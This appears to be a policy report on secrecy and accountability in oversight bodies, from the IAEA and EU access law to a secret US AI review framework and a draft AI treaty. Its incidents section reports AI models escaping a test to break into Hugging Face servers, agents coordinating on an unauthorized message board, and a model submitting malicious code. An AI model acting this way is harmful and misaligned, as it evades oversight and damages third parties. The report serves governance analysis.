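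Article 9 sets stricter rules for "sensitive documents", which officials have classified as confidential or higher to protect essential interests such as defence. Only people entitled to see such a document may handle a request for it. The institution needs the originator's consent to release it or list it in the public register, so the EU's transparency law includes originator control. In 2025 the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, issued 1,008 classified documents that it left off the register, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2026). People cannot request a particular document if they don't know that it exists.

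The Council received a record 3,881 requests in 2025. It released 74.1 per cent of the documents in full and refused 14.1 per cent. The Commission, which runs the EU's daily business, received 6,434 requests, according to the European Commission's *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026). It released 28.5 per cent of the documents in full and 48.7 per cent in part, and refused the rest. More than half of the exceptions it cited concerned personal data. Many of the partial releases may therefore have left out little more than names.

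When applicants asked the European Commission to review its response to a document request, a central unit gave wider access to about two thirds of the documents. The EU's General Court issued six judgments on Commission refusals in 2025 and annulled at least part of the decision in five. One concerned text messages between the Commission's president and the head of the drug company Pfizer. These results show that officials sometimes withhold more than the law allows, but not that most refusals are wrong, because people who go to court tend to have strong cases.

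Applicants often have to wait for a reply. In 2025, nearly a hundred journalists, citing the Ombudsman's statistics, complained that more than 60 per cent of the European Commission's replies to requests for documents were late, according to Agence Europe's *Approximately one hundred journalists criticise excessively slow procedures* (2025). Applicants can go to court when the Commission misses a deadline, but a reporter working on this week's story can't wait for a judgment.

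The UN Secretariat has no formal system for public requests, so it has no refusal rate to compare with the others. The United Nations' *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (2007) starts from the principle that the organization's work should be open and sets out how staff should classify exceptions. A companion bulletin covers access to the archives. In 2017 David Kaye, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, criticized the organization for lacking a general policy that would let the public request information.

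### The IAEA's unpublished policy

In February 1996 the IAEA's staff sent its Board a proposal to release most Board documents. They pointed out that nobody had ever defined the labels "restricted" and "for official use only", and that some governments probably handled the same papers more strictly than others. They also noted that the UN was becoming more open.

Under the proposal, documents of the Board and its committees would become public two years after the end of the year in which they were issued. Documents from 1993 or earlier would be released at once, and those from 1994 on 1 January 1997. Another year's documents would follow each January without a new decision.

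The staff proposed four exceptions. The Safeguards Implementation Report, the agency's detailed annual account of its inspections, would stay closed. So would papers about the Board's deliberations in closed session, papers the agency could not legally distribute, and "any other documents specified by the Board". The last exception would have let the Board withhold any document it chose.

The Board adopted a policy that year but never published the text. The United Nations record of the General Assembly session that opened in September 1996 does include a statement about the decision. According to the statement, practically all Board documentation older than two years was now declassified and would soon be available online. Outsiders could learn that the policy existed, but not which documents it covered.

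Almost none of this documentation appeared. *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (McIntosh and Burr, 2015) reports an investigation by FreedomInfo.org and the National Security Archive, an American research group that collects declassified records. The investigators began asking the IAEA in November 2014 whether it had a disclosure policy. Four months later, an official told them a committee had their question. They obtained the 1996 proposal from a source outside the agency, and the policy the Board adopted may differ from it.

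McIntosh and Burr found that the Board had released very few documents in 19 years, apart from its reports on Iran. Even the minutes of its 1950s meetings were closed. The agency had no formal system for requesting records and no regular procedure for declassifying old ones. It let each researcher visit the archives for only five days a month. One researcher received documents without being told that the agency had held back others from the same series, which made the missing papers a deep secret.

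People who had worked at the agency blamed excessive caution, too few staff, fear that the public would misunderstand technical material, and members' right to ask for confidentiality. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist and former intern in the safeguards division, thought officials were also afraid of criticism. Henry Sokolski, who runs an American research group on nuclear proliferation, recalled an unpublished report on how often the surveillance cameras in one country had been out of order. Current figures might help a country cheat, but old ones would mainly help outsiders judge the inspectors.

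The IAEA publishes a short statement of its safeguards conclusions every year, but not the full report behind it. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said in 2015 that the staff had proposed several times that the Board release the full report. If she is right, the governments on the Board were more secretive than the agency's staff. Since then, Iran has pressed the agency to send reports about Iran to fewer people, and the agency still distributes them confidentially.

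### Closed in Vienna, open in London

The IAEA sends its Board's documents to all member states and cannot control what they do with them. Britain and the United States eventually open many of their old files, so historians can find some of the agency's closed records in those countries' archives. Hamblin cited Board minutes from the British National Archives in a conference paper. Another historian, who had searched in Vienna for basic negotiating documents without success, told Hamblin how frustrating it was to read the paper.

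McIntosh and Burr published four records that a researcher could not have seen in Vienna. One is the record of a 1958 IAEA Board meeting about a scientific advisory council and fellowships. Another, from 1967, estimates that the agency would need 75 inspectors by 1969 to police a future treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. At a 1969 Board meeting, an Italian delegate mocked the agency's ambitions in peaceful nuclear explosions by comparing it to the fairy-tale stepmother who asks her mirror who is the fairest. The National Security Archive has also published two restricted Board papers on the design of the inspection system, *The Safeguards* (1959) and *Safeguards Against Diversion* (1960).

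The most sensitive of the four is an American telegram from 1976 that reproduces an inspection report on a research reactor in Taiwan. According to the report, the inspectors' cameras had failed, so they measured radiation from the used fuel to compensate and then installed closed-circuit television. Someone planning to remove fuel secretly would have found this useful in 1976, but it is hard to see what harm it could do forty years later.

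These records show that the agency keeps many papers closed without checking whether anyone still needs the secrecy. They don't prove that all its files in Vienna are harmless, because American and British officials had already decided that these ones were safe to release. Other files contain reactor designs that companies may still want to protect.

Relying on national archives also gives historians a lopsided view. They see the IAEA as American and British diplomats saw it, and learn much less from governments that keep their archives shut. Records that the agency never sent to members are even harder to find. Hamblin found memos by Ronald Silow, a scientist who had accused the agency of unethical behaviour, only because Silow had worked in a unit run jointly with the UN's food agency, which kept the memos in Rome. In Vienna, Hamblin found only a staff list with Silow's name crossed out.

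### What makes a disclosure rule work

The IAEA's 1996 proposal had some of the right features, including a list of exceptions and a date for automatic release. But outsiders could not read the policy the Board adopted, and nobody could make the Board follow it. The World Bank has a similar problem. Its outside experts have repeatedly made it release documents, but they cannot overturn its Board's decisions.

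An outside reviewer still needs a list of exceptions to judge a refusal against. If the rules let a body withhold whatever its Board specifies, a reviewer can only confirm that the Board specified it. EU judges have such a list and can demand specific reasons. In October 2025, the General Court annulled the Council's refusal to release member states' comments on migration laws, finding that the Council had relied on hypothetical risks.

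Automatic time limits on secrecy cover documents that nobody requests. The IAEA's archives fill more than five kilometres of shelves, and no panel could consider every file.

### Are security bodies different?

An AI inspectorate could object that governments wanting loans have a reason to put up with the World Bank's openness, while a government that admits inspectors may get little in return and could stay out of the agreement. EU members have also accepted a common court, and the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept one for an AI inspectorate.

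The EU's Council handles requests for defence and foreign policy documents under the same regulation as all other requests. Its low overall refusal rate is weak evidence of how it treats those subjects, because many requests concern ordinary legislation, and eight people from one public affairs consultancy made more than a fifth of the requests. Individual cases are better evidence. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Council had applied the exceptions for international relations and economic policy too broadly, although the applicant has appealed for more. In January 2026, after a lawyer complained about a refusal, the Ombudsman's office inspected a classified document on the Council's premises with Council officials present.

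The Ombudsman's inspection shows that an outsider can check whether a document deserves secrecy without making it public. But the member states' ambassadors first had to agree to the inspection, and the complaint was about exchanging tax information. The case therefore doesn't show that a government would let outsiders read an inspection report on its military data centres.

An AI inspectorate could copy the World Bank's appeals panel more easily than the EU's courts, provided that the new panel's members had security clearances and could review the governing board's decisions. In the data-centre case, a journalist could ask for the inspectors' report and appeal if the inspectorate refused. The panel could decide which parts to release at once and how long each of the others could be withheld.

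## Which parts of AI oversight need to be secret? National practice in 2025 and 2026

A panel that reviewed an inspectorate's refusals to release documents would have to decide what harm each part of a document could do if published. It could ask whether publication would help an attacker, who wants to steal a dangerous model or use one to break into computers, or an evader, who wants to keep a model away from inspectors. Governments that test advanced AI models already have to decide what to publish. In 2026 the United States kept nearly everything about its reviews private, while a British institute published detailed accounts of what American companies' models could do.

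### The American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials.

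The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner received the model. Officials and the developer would then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly so the partners could strengthen the defences of power grids and similar systems. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

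The reviews may not be fully voluntary, because a developer that declines one now knows that officials have another way to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and had to disable both models for everyone. The government did not disclose its security concern at first, and people later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days of private negotiation.

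The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official would not describe its contents, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." The next day the White House showed the framework to selected companies. They could not scan or photograph it, so they were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

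Officials have said little in public about why the document was kept secret. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

### Thirty records, sixty pages

The five senators had written on 3 August, before they knew the framework would stay private. They asked nine questions, including what standards officials used, which laws they relied on and how a company could contest a decision. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

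In September, 28 groups, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but not the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked in October how much the industry had influenced the framework.

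Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the framework, but not the classified benchmarks or threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created for government and industry to share and fix software flaws.

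The complaint argues that secrecy blocks every ordinary check on the programme. Congress cannot oversee it without seeing its terms, and "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Companies left out of the programme cannot tell why. Timing also mattered, because each new model could go through the review before the public learned how the review worked.

In September the two sides reached an agreement, and the group narrowed its request to four categories of record. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that handles cyber policy, replied for all four agencies that it would release nothing. The most detailed account of its letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on an AI news website. The government listed the withheld records in a Vaughn index, which describes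 each one and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

| Record withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

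Exemption 1 protects national security secrets, and according to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage". Exemption 3 applies where another law requires secrecy, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. The index contained no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

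The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. The framework may have been classified after company staff saw it, the official may have been wrong, or only a few passages may be classified. If only a few passages are classified, the agencies should normally release the rest, but according to the letter they could not separate out anything fit to publish.

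The other grounds for withholding look weaker when applied to the framework itself. The 2015 act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, a category that fits a list of software flaws much better than a procedure for reviewing models. Exemption 5 is meant for papers that stay within the government, but officials had already shown the final text to companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that filed its own request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this are "textbook public records".

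Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. A judge can read the seven pages in private before deciding, but Sagar found that judges who do this often defer to officials' predictions of harm.

### Rules

The rules of a review cover who takes part, which official they contact, how the government protects their models, and how they can appeal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, under the framework, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. A thief would expect these measures and would find the location of the computers more useful, but officials could black that out.

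Evaders gain even less, because they can decline a voluntary review. Secrecy mostly affects companies that might want to take part. Semafor found concern in the industry that firms that officials had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source firms were generally excluded from the discussions. The coalition warned in its letter that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their position.

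The fact that the document is still changing is a poor reason to keep it secret, since regulators publish drafts and an agency can date each version. A Semafor columnist compared the secrecy unfavourably with the public methods for approving drugs and testing cars, but suspected that the government had little to hide yet.

Reports from people who saw the framework support that suspicion. According to Axios, the framework covered closed models (those whose owners do not release the weights) that had state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it did not clearly define those abilities or risks. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Such a vague rule gives officials wide freedom to treat companies differently.

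The exemption for open models was probably the most important choice in the document. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a criminal might prefer one. There are also good reasons for the exemption, since nobody can recall an open model after its release and many researchers depend on open models. The public could debate the exemption only because somebody leaked it, which raises a concern close to the objection to secret law, even though the framework is described as voluntary.

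The legal basis is even easier to publish, because knowing which statute officials rely on cannot help a hacker. The only record the government has listed on the subject is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order, which it withheld as internal advice. Lawyers may need privacy while they argue about a draft, but officials could state the conclusion in one sentence. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures and access to the courts, which would also force the government to name its legal authority.

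### Thresholds and test questions

The benchmarks contain more that needs protecting, because a published hacking test can help both attackers and people trying to evade the test. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so its tests might include methods it uses itself or flaws that nobody has repaired. Publication would also spoil the tests, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that had already seen the answers would look more skilled than it was.

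The threshold itself has less need for secrecy than the tasks. If officials announced that a model counted as covered once it solved six out of ten tasks, nobody could do much with the number without knowing the tasks. The order also allows officials to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", and developers are the people most likely to evade the limit. Classifying the threshold therefore keeps it from the public more reliably than from potential evaders. Classification may also keep the threshold from some of the staff who need it. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* pointed out that most people at AI companies have no security clearance.

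Governments can publish some thresholds exactly. California's SB 53 uses a figure of 10^26 computing operations, and knowing it doesn't help anyone hack. A developer may stop just below that figure, so lawmakers have to revise such thresholds when smaller training runs become dangerous. For thresholds based on a model's abilities, officials could describe the ability publicly, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and outsiders could debate whether that was the right line.

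### Results in Washington and London

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, published findings from its tests of AI models until June 2026, when officials told it to stop. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for the unit to resume publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter credited the unit with showing publicly how leading Chinese models compared with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

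The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November it had still not resumed, and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

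Critics of the new arrangement feared that officials might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others argued that a unit closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence could matter a lot, because a warning that reaches the president may stop a dangerous release that a published report might not. That is a reason for the unit to advise the president, but it doesn't explain why the unit should stop publishing. Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of the government, in the science and technology ministry, and it publishes often.

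On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that the two OpenAI models took over the Institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. The newer model's median cost was $168 per run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

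The institute also reported that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was actively defending the network, and that a setup mistake had given the models more access than intended. An outsider who knew only that the models had "passed" would have overestimated the danger to a real company with an alert security team.

The drawback of such a report is that an attacker could learn from it that trying to get around the model's safeguards is worthwhile, and roughly what an attack would cost. But the result contains no method of attack, and OpenAI had already given its models its highest cyber rating. Network owners learned that hardening alone may not protect them if nobody is monitoring their networks. They far outnumber the attackers who would not otherwise have thought of trying the strongest models.

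Under the approach it set out in 2024, the British institute withholds details of its methods so that nobody can game the tests, and publishes selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. That May it reported on five models from large companies, identifying them only by colours such as Red and Purple. Readers could see how skilled the models were but could not ask a particular company to improve until the institute named the models in December.

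Its openness also depends on its own judgement and on companies' goodwill. No law requires it to publish results, so readers cannot tell how many embarrassing ones it has withheld. It could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 early because Anthropic declined. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework's text is secret, so outsiders could not check whether it influenced Anthropic's decision. British officials may not know either, since the United States left its allies "guessing", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

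### Participants

The companies whose models a government reviews have little need for anonymity, because everyone knows which firms build the strongest models. Trusted partners, such as banks and power companies, have a better claim to it. A partner that holds an unreleased hacking model is an attractive target because its security may be worse than the developer's. The American government gave a different reason for withholding the 28 messages, saying that it had derived the names from confidential customer lists. A rival could use those lists to poach customers.

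However, these names matter to everyone not on the list, because a trusted partner can use the model to find and repair flaws in its software weeks before its competitors can. Officials who choose the partners can therefore reward friends and punish critics, and Protect Democracy raised this suspicion. Nobody can investigate it without knowing who got access and why.

The risk of theft falls sharply once anybody can buy the model. The first messages in the index date from late June, when officials were approving partners for models that went on general release within weeks. By the end of October, the partners' names would have been of little use to a thief. The commercial reason for secrecy could last longer, but a government could give early access only to partners who agree to later publication. In the meantime, it could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each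 industry.

### Incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on how it had happened. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two AI risk research groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the two groups found from roughly 1,300 transcripts that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and some 700 of them had joined the attack.

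An early report could help an attacker if it described a hole that Hugging Face had not yet closed. Six weeks is usually enough time to close it, and other developers need the rest of the account to find the same weakness in their own test systems. The British institute similarly published an investigation in October, after its own July test went wrong and Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

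The organizations published these reports voluntarily. According to Axios, the American framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. State laws did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

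### What AI laws require

California and New York make publication the default and allow exceptions, whereas Article 78 of the EU AI Act specifies what regulators must keep confidential.

| | What the public gets | What stays hidden | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | To the state emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; closed to public records requests |
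| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and yearly reports from a new state office | Similar redactions | To the state within 72 hours; confidential |
| EU AI Act | Much less about risks, because developers give most documents to regulators | Article 78 protects trade secrets, source code, inspections, security and classified information | Developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to regulators |

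California requires a developer that redacts part of a document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and to keep the full version for five years. The description resembles a Vaughn index that everyone can read, and it makes the redactions shallow secrets. But a citizen who thinks a redaction goes too far cannot sue the company under the act, and only the state attorney general can seek penalties.

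The state may also pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, and from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymized yearly summary. The summary should be enough to show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers will not be able to use it to find out whose model caused one.

Article 78 is closer to the IAEA's rules. Officials may ask only for the information they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. For some AI systems used by police and border agencies, the documents stay on the agency's premises and only inspectors with security clearances may read them. Regulators must also consult the authority that supplied certain information before disclosing it to anyone else, but that authority has no outright veto, as it would under originator control.

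These are sensible precautions, but Article 78 does not oblige a regulator to publish its findings. Citizens can request the European Commission's documents under the EU's access law, but that law has its own exception for inspections. Both laws therefore give ample support to a regulator that prefers to say nothing. A statute that combined California's public documents and explained redactions with Europe's limits on collecting data would reveal more to citizens while reducing the amount of information a spy could steal.

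### Who may black out an assessor's report?

Private assessors sometimes see more than government testers do, and their contracts determine what they can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

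In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

The scope of assessors' access may matter more than the redactions, because assessors cannot report on a system they never saw. METR's broad access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of finding problems nobody asked it to look for. OpenAI's arrangement has a different advantage, since it uses four organizations and one may notice what another missed. If a report is delayed until after the model's release, any warning in it could come too late to affect it.

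Both companies can redact reports about themselves, and an assessor that objects has to consider whether it will be invited back. Readers would be better protected if every report marked each redaction, gave the reason for it and noted whether the assessor disputed it. An outsider with security clearance could then check the disputed redactions.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and a bank cannot make them leave. But their findings about individual banks are normally confidential, so the public may learn more from METR. An AI inspector could have both the examiner's right to stay and METR's right to publish, but neither company can permanently bind itself by contract to let an inspector stay.

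The Trump administration has asked companies to hire outside auditors too. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline to hire them under a nonbinding safety accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies that sign contracts with auditors this month could include the auditors' right to publish and a limit on how long a company can delay a report.

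## How an international AI inspectorate could be held to account

Auditors can bargain for the right to publish in their contracts with AI companies, while an international inspectorate's right to publish would depend on a treaty. No government has negotiated such a treaty, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted articles for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans until it can be done safely.

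### A draft treaty led by two governments

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. The undeclared run in the data-centre case would have broken the ban. If its roughly 5,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they could have passed the limit on the third day and done about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit, in seven weeks.

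An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would appoint the director-general of a technical body, could dismiss them, and would set the body's budget. Either government could veto the body's decisions. Members would send the body their declarations and what their spies and satellites had found, and it would combine these with its own inspection results.

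The draft requires staff to protect state and commercial secrets. Inspectors may not take data out of a training facility, and after a short-notice inspection they may share only information relevant to the agreement. But the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and may not "filter or withhold" information from them.

These duties conflict. Suppose the data centre is in China and an engineer there reports the undeclared run. The article on whistleblowers lets staff reveal the engineer's identity only when strictly necessary, but two paragraphs later it requires the inspectorate to send Beijing the whole report. A foreign government's tip would reach Beijing in the same way. Carnegie and Carson found that states gave the IAEA more intelligence once it protected secrets better, so this requirement could deprive the inspectorate of many of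 the tips it relies on.

Other members would get much less. The council could invite some of them to its sessions and show them sensitive material. A state that raised a complaint would be entitled only to "appropriate information". The technical body could give members a summary of its tests on a model. The director-general could share details with members or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, a standard that might not cover a model able to black out cities.

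The articles on inspections, disputes and reviews don't require anyone to publish findings. A state that attacks or sabotages a suspected project must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it doesn't have to publish its evidence.

The whistleblower protections are much broader than those in California or the EU. They cover contractors, officials, suppliers and relatives, and they cancel nondisclosure agreements and offer asylum. However, they apply only to people who tell the coalition or a member government about violations of the agreement or risks of human extinction. An inspector who complained that the director-general had suppressed a report might not qualify, and one who went to a newspaper would not.

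One serious check in this arrangement is that the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and neither has much reason to cover for the other. A director-general could not easily hide a Chinese violation from American analysts who had the same file. But short-notice inspections need the consent of both governments, so either could block a visit to its own defence ministry. The two governments could also agree to ignore each other's violations, and nobody else would have the information needed to object.

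### What other proposals leave out

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. Seven provide for on-site inspectors and five for whistleblower protection. The paper classes whistleblower protection as a way to find hidden chips, alongside satellites and power monitoring. Used this way, it helps inspectors monitor states and companies but provides no check on the inspectors themselves.

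Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave institutional design out of their paper. Scher and Thiergart cover only verification and self-reporting, setting aside enforcement and other parts of an agreement. This division of work is sensible, but it means plans for inspecting data centres are far more detailed than plans for overseeing the inspectors.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that a new organization set the conditions for relaxing the limits after a fixed period. Finke compares the options for ending an agreement by accuracy, verifiability, respect for sovereignty and precedent, but not by public accountability, even though the organization would decide when everyone had to accept the risk again.

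*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a body that would certify compliance through features built into chips and audit disputed cases. It lists three matters that still need working out: what the system would attest, what would trigger closer scrutiny and how responses would escalate. The list does not include oversight of the body itself, but the paper warns that poorer countries could end up with a verification system they "can use but cannot govern".

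### States that can check and states that must trust

If the inspectorate announced that someone had trained an undeclared model in a particular building, American and Chinese officials could check the announcement against their own satellite images and intercepted messages, but officials in Uruguay could not. The draft treaty would widen this gap. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check its code. France would have no equivalent right to check American or Chinese companies.

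Small states would also find AI inspections harder to judge than nuclear ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect, whereas testing an AI's abilities requires comparable skill. Anyone checking the inspectors' work would need that skill too. A government with few AI engineers could hire a physicist to review a uranium measurement, but would struggle to find someone who could tell whether a test of an AI's hacking ability had missed something.

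The draft lets members use force as a last resort if they have "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. An air strike could destroy a small country's data centre based on evidence that only two governments had seen. The council would review the strike afterwards, but the country's citizens would be no more able to test the evidence than Americans were before the invasion of Iraq.

Diplomacy has so far focused on the same two powers. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a proposal for the United States and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). Such warnings could prevent a disaster, but other countries would depend on what the two governments told them.

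Shared verification technology might help hold an inspectorate to account. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that an internationally accepted method of checking developers' claims could become a "common, trusted source of information". Krawec recommends a cheaper remedy, a public database modelled on the IAEA's internal one. The IAEA's system collects news reports, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission.

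A small state could use public sources to find some AI facilities and ask why inspectors had never visited a particular one, but not to find out what its chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for the largest sites, so a wider search would find more.

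### The data-centre case over ten years

The table covers the data-centre case from the day the inspectors find the saved model. It assumes that a foreign government supplied the tip, that the host country has no seat on the inspectorate's governing body, and that engineers need about three months to repair the grid software once they know its flaws.

| Time | IAEA-style confidentiality | Full publicity | Cleared overseers | Structured transparency |
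|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | The inspectors, their director and the host government know. **Fails:** grid companies get no warning. | Everyone knows everything. **Fails:** criminals get the flaws before engineers can repair them, and the informant is in danger. | The inspectors and a few overseers know, if the director tells them. | Member states know that the building failed the check. **Fails:** nobody knows about the grid flaws, because no agreed test looked for them. |
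| Three months | The governments on the board have a confidential report, and newspapers may have it too. | Outside engineers have tested the manager's story, and parliament is questioning the minister. | Overseers have read the power records. **Fails:** they need the supplier's consent to see the tip, and cannot tell voters what they have learned. | Members have asked for a hacking test, but the ministry may have moved the model. |
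| One year | If the board has found a breach, all members know of it, but not the evidence. | The public can judge the inspectors' work. **Fails:** governments have stopped sending tips. | The public may have a short summary. | The public knows of the breach, but not why the inspectors took so long to visit. |
| Ten years | **Fails:** the file stays closed unless the host agrees to open it. | Historians have the whole file, but probably few later ones to compare it with. | Historians can read the file only if the law set a release date. | Published codes can show that nobody altered the records, if somebody opens them. |

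The column for full publicity favors that option by assuming that the tip would still have arrived. Publishing the whole file could also help thieves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even inspectors who only certify how much computing power a building contains could inadvertently disclose its security systems.

The column for structured transparency depends on technology that, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), does not yet exist "at governance grade". The column for cleared overseers depends on the director informing them promptly, and intelligence agencies have often failed to do this with their own overseers.

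Each arrangement fails partly because it applies one rule to the whole file. The makers of the grid software need the list of flaws on the first day, while member states and the public need to know about the breach within days or weeks. The ministry may have good reasons to keep its purpose secret for years, and the informant may need protection for life. An inspectorate could set a separate timetable for each kind of information, starting with a duty to warn whoever can fix the flaws.

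### Six provisions and their costs

The treaty could require the inspectorate to publish every threshold, interpretation and exemption before it takes effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues states its main thresholds, but the director-general can change them with immediate effect for thirty days and can exempt activities considered safe, with no stated duty to tell the public. Published limits would need frequent revision, since developers could stop just below them. The strongest objection is that a precise list of banned research methods would show cheats which ideas were promising. The draft's list of permitted techniques would be much safer to publish.

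The inspectorate could easily publish yearly totals of inspections, refusals and vetoed visits for each country, though governments with bad figures would resent this. The main objection is that totals can mislead. A country with no refusals may be very open, or inspectors may have asked to see only its least sensitive buildings. The inspectorate should publish the totals only after the year ends, because the draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections in each country a year, and anyone cheating could see from a running total when the inspectors had used up their visits.

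The inspectorate could commit to its records and fix their release dates, which would stop a director from quietly rewriting a file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar commitment by operators, in which inspectors check random samples from records that the operator has already committed to. The inspectorate would have to pay archivists to prepare the files for release, and could not delay a release that later looked unwise.

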